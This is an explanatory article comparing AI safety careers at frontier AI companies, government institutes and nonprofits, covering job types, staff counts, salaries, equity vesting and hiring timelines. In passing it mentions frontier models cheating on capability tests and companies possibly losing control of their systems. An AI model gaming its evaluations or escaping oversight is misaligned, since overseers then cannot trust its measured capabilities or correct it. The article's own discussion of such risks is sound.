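# Choosing between AI safety jobs at frontier AI companies, governments and nonprofits

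## Who employs people to work on AI safety, and in what jobs

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether because people misuse a system or because it acts in ways its makers did not intend. In 2025, somewhere over a thousand people worldwide worked on it full time. Most of them worked for one of three kinds of employer: frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known); government bodies that test or regulate those models; and nonprofits that study the models and the companies from outside. Universities and small firms employed the rest. These employers all recruit much the same people, and the frontier companies usually pay more.

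### What makes a job a safety role

A safety role is a job whose main purpose is to reduce serious harm from AI. Most such jobs fall into four kinds, though people move between them and members of a small team may do several kinds of work.

Alignment researchers try to make models do what people intend, and to notice when they don't. Some work on interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Evaluators design and run structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, for example whether it can break into a computer network. Security staff protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the owner's safeguards. People in policy and governance write rules, either for legislators or within a company, such as when it may release a model and after which tests. *Should you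 work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a review by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists much the same jobs.

Some jobs fit more than one of these categories. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* that Anthropic was recruiting analysts to stop its models from helping anyone build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. The work requires an evaluator's knowledge of what the models can do and a security officer's habit of thinking like an attacker.

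The line between safety and product work is harder to draw. Suppose an engineer at a frontier company builds a tool that monitors an AI agent and stops it before it does something dangerous. The tool also helps the company sell the agent, because banks will now trust it not to delete their files. Whether the engineer has a safety role depends on the job's main purpose, and the best evidence is what the team does when safety and sales conflict. A safety team would spend a month on a rare, catastrophic failure that no customer has complained about. If the sales department decides what the team works on, the engineer has a product job, even though the work also improves safety.

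In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the kind they prefer. 80,000 Hours says this is widely considered an alignment technique, but that it also arguably sped up the whole field, leaving less time to deal with the risks. The organisation guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but acknowledges that people disagree sharply about which research does. Defining safety jobs by their purpose therefore doesn't establish what they achieve. The definition also excludes some useful people, such as an operations manager who coordinates a safety team's work with the rest of the company.

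### What each kind of employer can do

Only a company can change its own model. Its safety staff can alter the training, add monitoring before release, or argue for delaying the release. They also have access to stronger models, more computing power and more information about the company's plans than outsiders do.

The three government bodies that matter most here differ in whether they can give orders or only advise. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, has influence but cannot give orders. Its stated mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it tests models, works with their developers and briefs policymakers. In a 2026 advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, AISI promised "direct lines to No. 10", the Prime Minister's office.

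The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that in June 2025 the Commerce Secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and turned it more towards the commercial potential of AI, while keeping its testing work. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to the page of that name by NIST, its parent agency, CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It also has the job of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. A presidential order in 2026 set up a voluntary framework for evaluation and early access to frontier models, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet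 may not get far*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the centre's director resigned in July after three months in the post.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so some of its staff are closer to regulators than to researchers.

Nonprofits have neither of these powers, but they can publish a judgement that the company under examination did not write. METR, in Berkeley, California, evaluates frontier models and the risks they pose. Apollo Research also specialises in evaluations, and Redwood Research does technical safety research. Think tanks such as RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) do the equivalent in policy. The case for this work is that outsiders otherwise see very little. Benton (2026) warned in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that a company could lose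 control of its systems without the public ever knowing. But outside evaluators generally see unreleased systems only if the company lets them. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that it planned to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

### How many people do this work

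All counts of people working on AI safety are estimates, and they differ. The broadest, from September 2025, is about 1,100 full-time staff, with about 620 in technical work and 490 in policy, advocacy and related fields. A researcher searched for organisations doing AI safety work, partly with an AI research tool, then went through their websites and guessed how many full-time staff each had. The same researcher estimated 400 for 2022.

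That count is least reliable for the companies. It lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, figures based partly on how much safety research the companies had published. A later count is much higher. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the March Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), reports that roughly 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, focused on making AI safe. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. In government, the UK AI Security Institute alone reports over 100 technical staff, whereas the 2025 count had 75 people in all roles.

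| Employer | Count of September 2025 | Other figure |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier companies | about 110 | about 373 at four companies (Olson, as summarised by Mentat) |
| Government bodies | about 135 | over 100 technical staff at AISI alone |
| Nonprofits, universities and small firms | about 865 | none |

Replacing the 110 with the column's figure raises the companies' share of the field from a tenth to a little over a quarter. That share is probably more accurate, but it is still rough. Mentat points out that the column's counting method is undisclosed and that "safety" could include anything from alignment research to moderating abusive users. The bottom row undercounts some organisations and overcounts others. A Berkeley centre listed with 10 technical staff had about 18, by the estimate of someone who works there, while a Cambridge institute listed with 25 people had perhaps a quarter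 of them on relevant work. Even so, both sets of figures put most safety staff outside the frontier companies.

Safety is a small part of the business at frontier AI companies. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). The company has estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026), though this figure doesn't show what share of its staff work on safety. Most of the jobs that frontier companies advertise are not safety roles. The research group Epoch AI found that sales and related roles had grown within a year from 17% to 31% of the openings at Anthropic, and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

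### Where people come from and where they go

Many newcomers enter the field through fellowships, short programmes that pair a trainee with an experienced researcher. MATS, one of the best known, had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 round and made about 120 offers. In its publicity, MATS says it has had 446 fellows over four years, and that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded a start-up in the field.

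The 80% may be too high. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 replied. Its own analysts treat the results as an upper bound, warning that engaged and successful alumni tend to be the ones who answer. The survey also doesn't show how many graduates went to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, because it doesn't define "frontier lab" and the shares reported under that category look implausibly high.

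A separate review of about 650 alumni of nine fellowships, including those run by MATS and GovAI, found that around 30 (4.5%) worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams. This figure is rough too, because the reviewer sorted the jobs quickly, using personal judgement. Even the people who hold these jobs find them hard to classify. In a 2024 MATS survey, three alumni said they worked on AI capabilities, meaning making models more powerful, but one of them described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model.

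Experienced people move between companies, governments and nonprofits. Jade Leung, the UK AI Security Institute's chief technology officer, came from OpenAI's governance team, and the institute's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was leaving a large grantmaker to help design the character of Anthropic's models. Benton moved from Anthropic's safety team to the nonprofit METR in 2026. In the same weeks, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, credit his resignation with a surge of public attention. These few well-publicised moves cannot show which way most people are going.

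### The common belief, and how career advice has changed

Many of the people who made these moves acted on some version of the belief that a person worried about AI risk does the most good in a safety team at a frontier company, because the models are there and so are the people who decide what to do with them. Few have put it so bluntly in writing. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, Nolan reports, though parts of that community have since broken with the company. Holden Karnofsky, a prominent example, co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) and then joined Anthropic. In an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, he described ways of having an impact that he considers unique to frontier companies.

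80,000 Hours, the closest thing the field has to a common careers office, has never endorsed the belief outright. In its first review, published in June 2023, it thought that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seemed reasonably inclined towards safety, but it was not confident enough to recommend any of them. A year later, 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) wrote in a forum post that events since that review had made them more concerned about working for these companies. OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and lost the struggle that followed, and several senior safety staff had left the company, citing a lack of support.

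80,000 Hours' August 2024 advice on working at frontier AI companies draws on three surveys of people it regards as experts, and concludes that "it's complicated". It described some safety roles at these companies as "probably among the highest-impact jobs out there", but advised readers to avoid most other jobs there unless they had great trust in the leadership. It also said that jobs at government institutes and nonprofits could be as good or better in some circumstances. When a critic called on 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board altogether, it kept listing some roles there. It replied that security staff would do good even at a reckless company, by helping to prevent the theft of its models.

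80,000 Hours discloses in a footnote that it has a tie to Anthropic, one of the companies it assesses. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

Since then the advice has become far more urgent about AI and somewhat less focused on the companies. 80,000 Hours (2025) reorganised its work around artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks, which it thought companies could plausibly build by 2030. In 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), its job board manager declared an "all-hands-on-deck situation" and stopped posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. 80,000 Hours did not recommend joining a frontier company as part of either change. In September 2026, the career path menu in its *How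 to use your career to mitigate AI risk* had nine entries focused on AI, with governance and policy first, technical research second, and no separate entry for working at a frontier company.

80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells people already working at AI companies that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon", and gives three examples from OpenAI of how to use it. Some current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities, while Leung left for AISI and Daniel Kokotajlo left to found a forecasting nonprofit. In May 2026, Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, was still going through the arguments on both sides in *Your Biggest Lever*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. That November, Wiblin's *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026) told readers who could not change jobs that the general public as a whole probably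 has more influence over the outcome than the AI companies do.

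## What each job pays, and why companies can pay more

For technical safety researchers, METR now offers salaries close to those at the frontier companies, while government bodies often pay half as much or less. The companies' remaining advantage over METR is equity (shares in the employer or rights to them), which can add hundreds of thousands of dollars a year to a researcher's pay. Anthropic's equity has also been easier to turn into cash since the company listed on the stock market in November 2026.

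### What employers advertise

Job advertisements are the best public guide to what a newcomer would earn. Salary websites depend on what users choose to report, and they mix recent offers with old ones. American nonprofits must report the pay of their best-paid staff in their tax filings, but the filings are published long after the work is done. Companies' advertisements usually state the salary but leave out the size of the equity grant.

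In 2025, Anthropic advertised alignment research posts in the United States with salaries starting at about $315,000. One informal estimate put its offers to mid-level engineers and researchers in late 2025 at about $550,000 a year, including equity. Google DeepMind advertised some American safety research posts in 2025 at roughly $136,000 to $245,000, plus a bonus and shares in its parent company, Alphabet. In December 2025, OpenAI offered $555,000 plus equity for a head of preparedness to lead its work on catastrophic risks, but most safety researchers hold far less senior posts. These figures are at least about a year old, and current offers are probably higher.

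In 2026 METR advertised a research post with a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, and was willing to consider much more for exceptional researchers. By August its highest advertised salary was $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider story. METR's careers page calls its base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", and METR matches employees' pension contributions up to 8% of salary. Around the end of 2023, it was offering $158,000 to $276,000. The 2026 range of $250,000 to $450,000 is about 60% higher at both ends, though the posts may not be identical.

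AISI pays more than the British civil service normally does. In 2025 it advertised research posts at £65,000 to £145,000, or about $88,000 to $196,000. This pay combines an ordinary civil service salary with a "technical talent allowance", which made up slightly more than half of the total at the top level. AISI's pension contribution of about 29% is far more generous than most private employers', but it applies only to the ordinary salary.

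The General Schedule, the pay table for most white-collar US federal staff, capped salaries at $195,200 in 2025, and the cap changes only slightly from year to year. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has its own pay bands but the same cap. An agency can ask for permission to pay more for a post that needs exceptional expertise, normally up to a cabinet secretary's salary, which was $250,600 in 2025. Even with this rare exception, a CAISI researcher would earn only about what METR offers at the bottom of its range.

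The EU AI Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Its staff pay a tax to the EU instead of national income tax, so they keep more of their salary than most people who earn the same amount. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that these salaries would be good in almost any other sector but don't compete with what AI experts can earn.

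| Employer | Salary | Equity | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment research | from about $315,000 | yes | 2025 |
| OpenAI, head of preparedness | $555,000 | yes | 2025 |
| Google DeepMind, some US safety research posts | about $136,000 to $245,000, plus bonus | yes (Alphabet) | 2025 |
| METR, research | $250,000 to $450,000, with a top advertised salary of $503,000 | no | 2026 |
| AISI, research | about $88,000 to $196,000 | no | 2025 |
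| US federal staff, including CAISSI | normally no more than $195,200 | no | 2025 |
| EU AI Office | $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed | no | 2025 |

Part of the difference in salary goes toward rent, because METR and most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's researchers are in the San Francisco area, where housing costs much more than in Brussels.

### Equity, and when staff can sell it

Most companies grant equity as stock options or restricted stock units. An option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed on the day of the grant, so it pays only if the share price rises above that level. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share, which has some value unless the company fails.

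In either case, the employee earns the equity by staying at the company, a process called vesting that commonly takes four years. Many employers add a "cliff", usually of one year, and employees who leave before then get no equity. After the cliff, the rest vests monthly or quarterly. Some AI companies have shortened or dropped the cliff to attract recruits.

Vested shares are only useful as pay if the employee can sell them. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, after selling shares to investors at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. Staff and other existing shareholders agreed to a lock-up, which temporarily bars them from selling most of the rest. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), the lock-up releases further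 batches of shares on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February, and the remainder in steps over the following year.

An employee waiting for a release date bears the risk that the share price will fall. Anthropic's shares fell by about a fifth in their first two days of trading, from $111.50 at the opening to $88.30 at the end of the second day. MarketWatch warns that the releases could push the price down further, because they will add far more shares to the market than the company sold in the offering.

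EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) multiplied Anthropic's offering price by the 2.8 billion shares tied to employees' options and stock units. Across about 5,300 employees, that is an average of $43.9 million each. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, described much the same sum as a windfall. But that sum is before tax and before the fixed price employees have to pay to use their options, and it includes some equity that has not vested.

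The average also hides large differences between early and recent staff. At least 400 early hires will be worth $100 million or more, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…* (Fore, 2026). They joined when the shares were worth a tiny fraction of today's price. If an early employee received $1 million in shares and the price then rose a hundredfold, that grant is now worth $100 million. For a $1 million grant made today to grow as much, Anthropic would have to be worth over $100 trillion, roughly the yearly output of the world economy. The wealth of existing staff is therefore a poor guide to the value of a new offer.

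The other companies' shares differ in how easily staff can sell them. Google DeepMind's employees receive shares in Alphabet, which has been publicly traded since 2004, originally as Google, so they can generally sell once the shares vest. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing and had a valuation of $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. The listing is expected in 2027, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Until it lists, employees can sell only when the company organises or allows a sale, as in October 2025, when current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion in shares. Anthropic's employees were in a similar position before its listing, and some sold part of their shares privately to investors, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*.

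### Why companies can pay more

Equity lets a company pay people without spending cash. When Anthropic promises shares to a researcher, the other shareholders will each own a smaller part of the company. They accept this because they expect the staff to make the company more valuable. Anthropic employees' options and stock units cover shares equal to about a fifth of those already in issue. Investors also supply cash for salaries. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion from its public offering, before fees, and listed hiring and retaining staff among the possible uses.

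A researcher's pay is also small compared with the cost of computing. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026), or about $1.7 million per employee. Computing is the company's largest expense (Tully, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026). OpenAI's costs were $34 billion in 2025, and close to half went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*).

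With bills of this size, a small gain in efficiency can pay for very large salaries. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on computing and pays 50 researchers $1 million each, or $50 million in total, to make its training more efficient. If they reduce the computing bill by 1%, the company saves $100 million, so the team would be worth hiring even if it had only a 50% chance of success. If a nonprofit with a computing budget of $10 million hired the same team and got the same 1% improvement, it would save $100,000, enough to employ one of the researchers for about five weeks.

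This comparison counts what an offer costs on the day the company makes it. At the offering price, Anthropic's staff equity was worth around ten times a year's spending on computing at the rate of the second quarter of 2026, but much of that value came from the share price rising after the company granted the equity.

Competition from rivals forces a company to pay researchers more of what they are worth to it. If only one company could use a researcher's skills, it could pay a little more than a university does and keep the rest of the gain. DeepMind's staff cost about $345,000 each around the time Google bought it in 2014, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Top pay had reached $500,000 by 2017, and top-level software engineers could earn more than $700,000 by around 2023. Meta then went on a hiring spree that raised pay for leading researchers again. Transformer reported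 in 2025 that technical staff at the top companies could easily earn packages worth seven figures, and in some cases hundreds of millions of dollars. When a researcher leaves for a rival, the company loses their work and the rival gains a good knowledge of what the company has tried and what worked.

These arguments apply most directly to people who make models cheaper or more capable. A safety researcher may not reduce computing costs, and may even raise them by asking for more tests. Companies still seem to pay safety researchers on much the same scale. The evidence is indirect because companies don't publish pay by team, but they advertise safety jobs under the same titles as other research jobs, such as "research engineer" and "research scientist".

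AI companies have good reasons to pay safety researchers well. Many alignment researchers could move to a team that trains more capable models, sometimes in the same building. If the safety team paid half as much, it would lose researchers who care about both safety and money. Safety work can also bring in revenue. If a new model will earn a company an extra $10 million a day, a better evaluation team that finishes the tests needed for release three days sooner earns the company $30 million. The revenue reason applies only to safety work that speeds up a sale, but a company that pays too little could lose any safety researcher whose skills are useful to other teams.

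### What holds down pay in government and at nonprofits

Governments use fixed pay grades so that people with similar responsibilities earn similar amounts and managers cannot reward their friends. But a grade that suits most specialists may be far too low to attract an AI researcher with an offer from OpenAI. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the EU's rigid pay scales leave little room to attract people from the private sector.

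Politicians also have to defend high salaries in public. In Britain, the highest government salaries need approval from a Treasury minister, and departments publish what their most senior officials earn. A minister who approves £400,000 for a 30-year-old researcher can expect newspapers to compare the salary with nurses' pay. That criticism comes immediately, while the benefit of a well-staffed testing institute may be that a disaster doesn't happen.

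AISI's allowance shows that a government can choose to loosen its pay grades. AISI has also grown faster than the EU AI Office. It had around 250 employees in August 2025, when the Office had more than 125, and at least two people moved from the Office to AISI that year. Pay probably helped, but AISI also started with £100 million, more than twice the Office's €46.5 million. It can employ people of nearly all nationalities in many technical roles, whereas the Office can hire only EU citizens and takes months to do it.

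Nonprofits aren't bound by pay grades, but they can't grant shares because nobody owns them. They pay salaries out of donations, fees and contracts, and the sums are small by the industry's standards. If METR paid each of its 35 people $400,000, the salaries would come to $14 million a year. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent that much on computing about every seven hours. To protect its independence, METR also accepts no money from frontier companies or their employees, which rules out donations from employees whom Anthropic's listing has just made rich. It does accept free computing from the companies.

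American law forbids a charity to pay its leaders or other insiders more than is reasonable, and the tax authority can fine those who receive the excess. "Reasonable" means what similar organisations would ordinarily pay for similar work, and a charity can use salaries at for-profit companies as evidence. A charity must also pay a 21% tax on the part of certain employees' pay that exceeds $1 million a year. A charity can therefore legally match a company's salary of $500,000, but the tax would make matching a package of several million dollars expensive.

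### METR is short of people, not money

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, thinks a shortage of people now limits the organisation more than a shortage of money. She would like a team many times larger. According to 金融界's summary, she told Business Insider that METR has been able to raise the money for this but cannot find enough suitable researchers. Neev Parikh, who works there, said the shortage of researchers already limits which questions METR can study, and that he would be glad to see the whole field grow tenfold.

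Her statement is fairly credible, because the head of a nonprofit usually has a reason to say that it needs donations, and Barnes said the opposite. METR has also offered salaries of up to $503,000, which it would hardly do if it were short of money.

If Barnes is right, low salaries cannot explain METR's difficulty in hiring, but the lack of equity still could. METR's president, Chris Painter, acknowledged that it pays close to what the companies do but offers no shares. When equity makes up two-fifths of a company's package, a nonprofit that matches only the salary offers much less. Barnes's remark also doesn't establish how many more people would come for twice the pay. METR has raised its salaries by about 60% since late 2023 and is still short of staff, but the companies have raised their pay too, so this doesn't clearly show whether higher pay would attract more people.

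There may be too few people with the right skills. Many people want to enter the field, and the MATS fellowship turns away the great majority of its applicants. But METR needs researchers who can find out what a frontier model can do, including when the model cheats on the test, and few people have done that before. If such people are scarce, METR could fill its posts by doubling its pay, but many of the recruits would come from other nonprofits or AISI, so the field as a whole would gain much less than METR. Training more researchers would help everyone, but it takes years.

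Painter also suggested a remedy unrelated to pay. He thinks more company employees might join METR if governments set up a clear regulatory system that gave organisations like it an established role. He may be right that some stay at their companies because they doubt outsiders' findings will have much effect.

Pay is a bigger part of the hiring problem in government. AISI's best-paid researchers earn less than the lowest salary METR offers, even before counting equity, and most of the EU AI Office's advertised salaries are lower still. For a mid-career researcher with a family, that difference can decide which job they take.

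### Three offers over four years

In this invented example, a mid-career researcher has offers from a frontier company, a nonprofit and a government institute. The figures fall within or close to the ranges above. The company offers a salary of $350,000, plus stock units worth $1 million at today's price, which vest evenly over four years with a one-year cliff. The nonprofit offers the same salary and no equity. The government institute offers $150,000. The example ignores pay rises, bonuses, pensions and further grants of equity.

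Over four years the company would pay $1.4 million in salary and $1 million in shares, if the share price did not change. But most people would rather have $1 million in cash than $1 million in shares that they cannot sell yet. The shares may fall, possibly just when the company is laying people off, so the researcher could lose savings and salary together. The example therefore discounts the shares by 30%, to $700,000.

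The right discount is a matter of judgement. A larger one would make sense for OpenAI, whose shares have no public market, and a smaller one for Alphabet, which has many other businesses. Anthropic's future is hard to predict. Its revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026, down from 144% in the quarter before. Tully calculates that the company has committed to spend about $441 billion on computing under contracts it cannot cancel. Needham, an investment bank, expects the shares to reach $150.

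| Outcome | Company | Nonprofit | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays four years, shares discounted by 30% | $2,100,000 | $1,400,000 | $600,000 |
| Stays four years, share price halves | $1,900,000 | $1,400,000 | $600,000 |
| Stays four years, share price doubles | $3,400,000 | $1,400,000 | $600,000 |
| Leaves after 18 months, shares discounted by 30% | $787,500 | $525,000 | $225,000 |
| Stays four years, shares discounted by 30%, after tax | $1,190,000 | $840,000 | $390,000 |

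The rows where the share price halves or doubles assume that it does so soon after the researcher joins and then stays there. They apply no discount to the shares, because the outcome is known. The company's lead over the nonprofit is entirely in shares, so it ranges from $500,000 if the price halves to $2 million if it doubles. Its lead over the government institute changes proportionally less, because $800,000 of it is salary. If the shares became worthless, the researcher would still have earned as much as at the nonprofit and more than twice as much as in government.

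A researcher who leaves the company after 18 months has vested 18 of 48 months' worth of shares. At the starting price these are worth $375,000, or $262,500 after the discount, and the researcher gives up the other $625,000. Someone who leaves after 11 months gets no shares. If the researcher who left after 18 months works at the nonprofit for the remaining 30 months, their four-year total is $1,662,500, which is $262,500 more than the nonprofit alone would have paid.

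Leaving becomes harder if the shares do well. If the price has doubled by the 18th month, an employee who leaves gives up unvested shares worth $1.25 million, more than three years' salary. This creates a conflict of interest for someone whose job may include arguing against a profitable release.

Tax narrows the differences because higher earners pay a larger share of each extra dollar, especially in California. The last row of the table assumes that tax takes 40% of the nonprofit salary, half of whatever the company pays above that salary, and 35% of the government salary. The gap between company and nonprofit pay then falls from $700,000 to $350,000. An offer from the EU AI Office would compare better after tax than before. If tax took 20% of a $120,000 salary, the employee would keep $96,000 a year, almost the same as from a $150,000 government salary taxed at 35%.

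The timing of the tax can matter as much as the rate. In the United States and Britain, an employee of a listed company generally owes income tax on stock units when the shares vest, based on that day's price. If the employee keeps the shares and the price falls, the tax bill stays the same. Selling enough shares immediately to cover the tax reduces this risk, and many employers do it automatically. Stock options follow different rules, which are complicated enough that it is worth paying for advice before accepting the options.

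The size of the equity grant is the least certain number in the example, because companies rarely advertise it. A candidate should ask for the grant's value, the number of shares and the share price that the company used to calculate the value. A grant worth $1 million at Anthropic's opening price of $111.50 contained about 8,970 shares. By the end of the next day, those shares were worth about $792,000.

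## Why companies hire faster, and how other employers can compete

A company can often make an offer, and demand an answer, before a government agency has finished ranking its applicants. Governments therefore lose some people who would have accepted their lower pay. Nonprofits don't have to follow such procedures, but they have few senior staff who can judge and train newcomers. Much of the delay in government has a good reason, though AISI has shown that a public body can grow quickly if the government sets it up to do so.

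### One candidate, four employers

Suppose a researcher with American and Italian citizenship starts looking for a safety role on 1 March. She applies to a frontier company, a nonprofit, a US federal agency and the EU AI Office, and all four want to hire her.

A recruiter at the company reads her CV and calls her within days. She takes a timed programming test, perhaps does a longer research exercise, and then interviews with the team for about a day. The company checks her references and makes an offer. Frontier companies don't publish how long this takes. SC Media's *Modernizing federal hiring*, an opinion column, calls 30 days standard across the private sector. At that pace, her offer would arrive on 31 March, though a very selective company may well take longer. The offer comes with a deadline, which in this example is two weeks.

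The company can move this fast because few people have a say. A manager with a budget can create the post, choose the person and negotiate the pay. American employment law usually lets the company dismiss a recruit who turns out badly, so a hiring mistake is easier to correct than it would be in government. A company with thousands of employees also has full-time recruiters and many researchers to share the interviewing.

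The nonprofit follows similar steps and may add a paid work trial, in which the candidate does real work for several days or weeks. A trial is a better guide than an interview to whether someone can investigate a model without much help, but it takes up the time of senior researchers, whom the nonprofit can least spare. If eight finalists each do a one-week trial that takes two days of a senior researcher's time, filling one post takes 16 working days of senior researchers' time. They then have to train the new hire as well, which is a heavy load at an organisation as small as METR. The candidate might hear back at the end of April.

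The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025) describes what a federal agency must do before candidates can apply for most civil service posts. Under a presidential order of October 2025, a committee in each agency must approve every vacancy. Staff then list the job's duties and the skills it needs, and classify it, which sets its grade and therefore its pay. The advertisement must contain 18 items, including the duty station and the method of rating applicants. A 2025 reform added four essay questions for all but the most junior posts, including one on how the applicant would advance the President's executive orders.

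After applications close, personnel staff check which applicants are eligible, usually only US citizens, and then which are qualified. They test the qualified applicants and set a pass mark, and the hiring manager interviews some of those who pass. Military veterans may get preference. After a candidate accepts an offer, the agency checks her background, and she also needs a security clearance if the job involves classified information.

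A Secret clearance typically takes several months, according to *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 report by the legal think tank Institute for Law & AI. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most closely held intelligence can take six months to more than a year. Not every government safety job requires a clearance. For instance, the evaluations that CAISI leads are unclassified.

US federal hiring took 101 days on average in the 2024 financial year. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel agency, still used that figure as the baseline in its *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals*, with a target of 80 days. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024) divides the 101 days into 55 from the manager's request to fill the post to the accepted offer, and 46 from then to the first day at work.

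She should not rely on those dates. The average covers clerks and park rangers as well as engineers, and it leaves out unfilled posts, such as those caught in the 2025 hiring freeze. OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Annual Performance Plan* (2026) acknowledges that the agency lacks complete and reliable data on hiring across the government. Agencies also measure hiring times differently. *The watchdog gets watched* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, had left some data out of its own hiring times and had not used a consistent starting point. The Institute for Law & AI found that hiring AI specialists routinely takes three to six months, even through the expedited routes.

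Her Italian passport makes her eligible for the EU AI Office, whose staff must all be EU citizens. Her nationality could also help or hurt her chances, depending on how many Italians already work there. András Baneth, the consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that he doubted there was any fixed rule on the mix of nationalities, but thought there was an unspoken political wish for a mix. Transformer reported that this pressure had slowed recruitment, which takes several months. Senior posts can take much longer to fill. Applications to be the Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty the following autumn.

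| Employer | Main steps | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier company | Screening, tests, interviews, references | About 30 days in the private sector generally |
| Nonprofit | Much the same, often with a work trial | No general figure, probably one to three months |
| US federal agency | Approval, classification, advertisement, ranking, interviews, background check | 101 days on average, and three to six months by the expedited routes for specialists |
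| US agency, job needing Top Secret access | The same, plus the clearance | Six months to over a year for the clearance alone |
| EU AI Office | Citizenship check, selection, informal balancing of nationalities | Several months |

### What the delay costs

The company's deadline in this example is 14 April, before any of the other three employers has made an offer. The candidate can take the company's job or turn it down for jobs she may never be offered. A cautious person takes the job, even if she would rather work for a government.

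Risto Uuk, who leads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that potential recruits to the EU's AI Office in Brussels had taken other jobs while their applications progressed. He gave no number, and he has some reason to stress the Office's troubles because he wants it to be larger. But the Office was short of staff. When the EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, the Office's safety unit had no head. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued that the units for AI compliance and safety alone needed at least 200 people, far more than the whole Office then had.

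A recent American example is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend federal networks and critical infrastructure. About a third of its staff left in the first year of the second Trump administration. By September 2026, CISA had screened and hired about 250 people who could not start because they were waiting for clearances, as Smalley (2026) reported in *CISA head says agency must change quickly*. That is about two-fifths of the roughly 600 jobs that the Homeland Security Secretary promised in June to refill. If each of the 250 waits three months, CISA loses about 62 years of work. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, accurately calls them "prospective" hires, since any of them can still take another job.

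CISA isn't an AI safety body, and the figure of 250 doesn't show how many people gave up. But frontier companies also need security specialists, and can put most of them to work without waiting for a government clearance.

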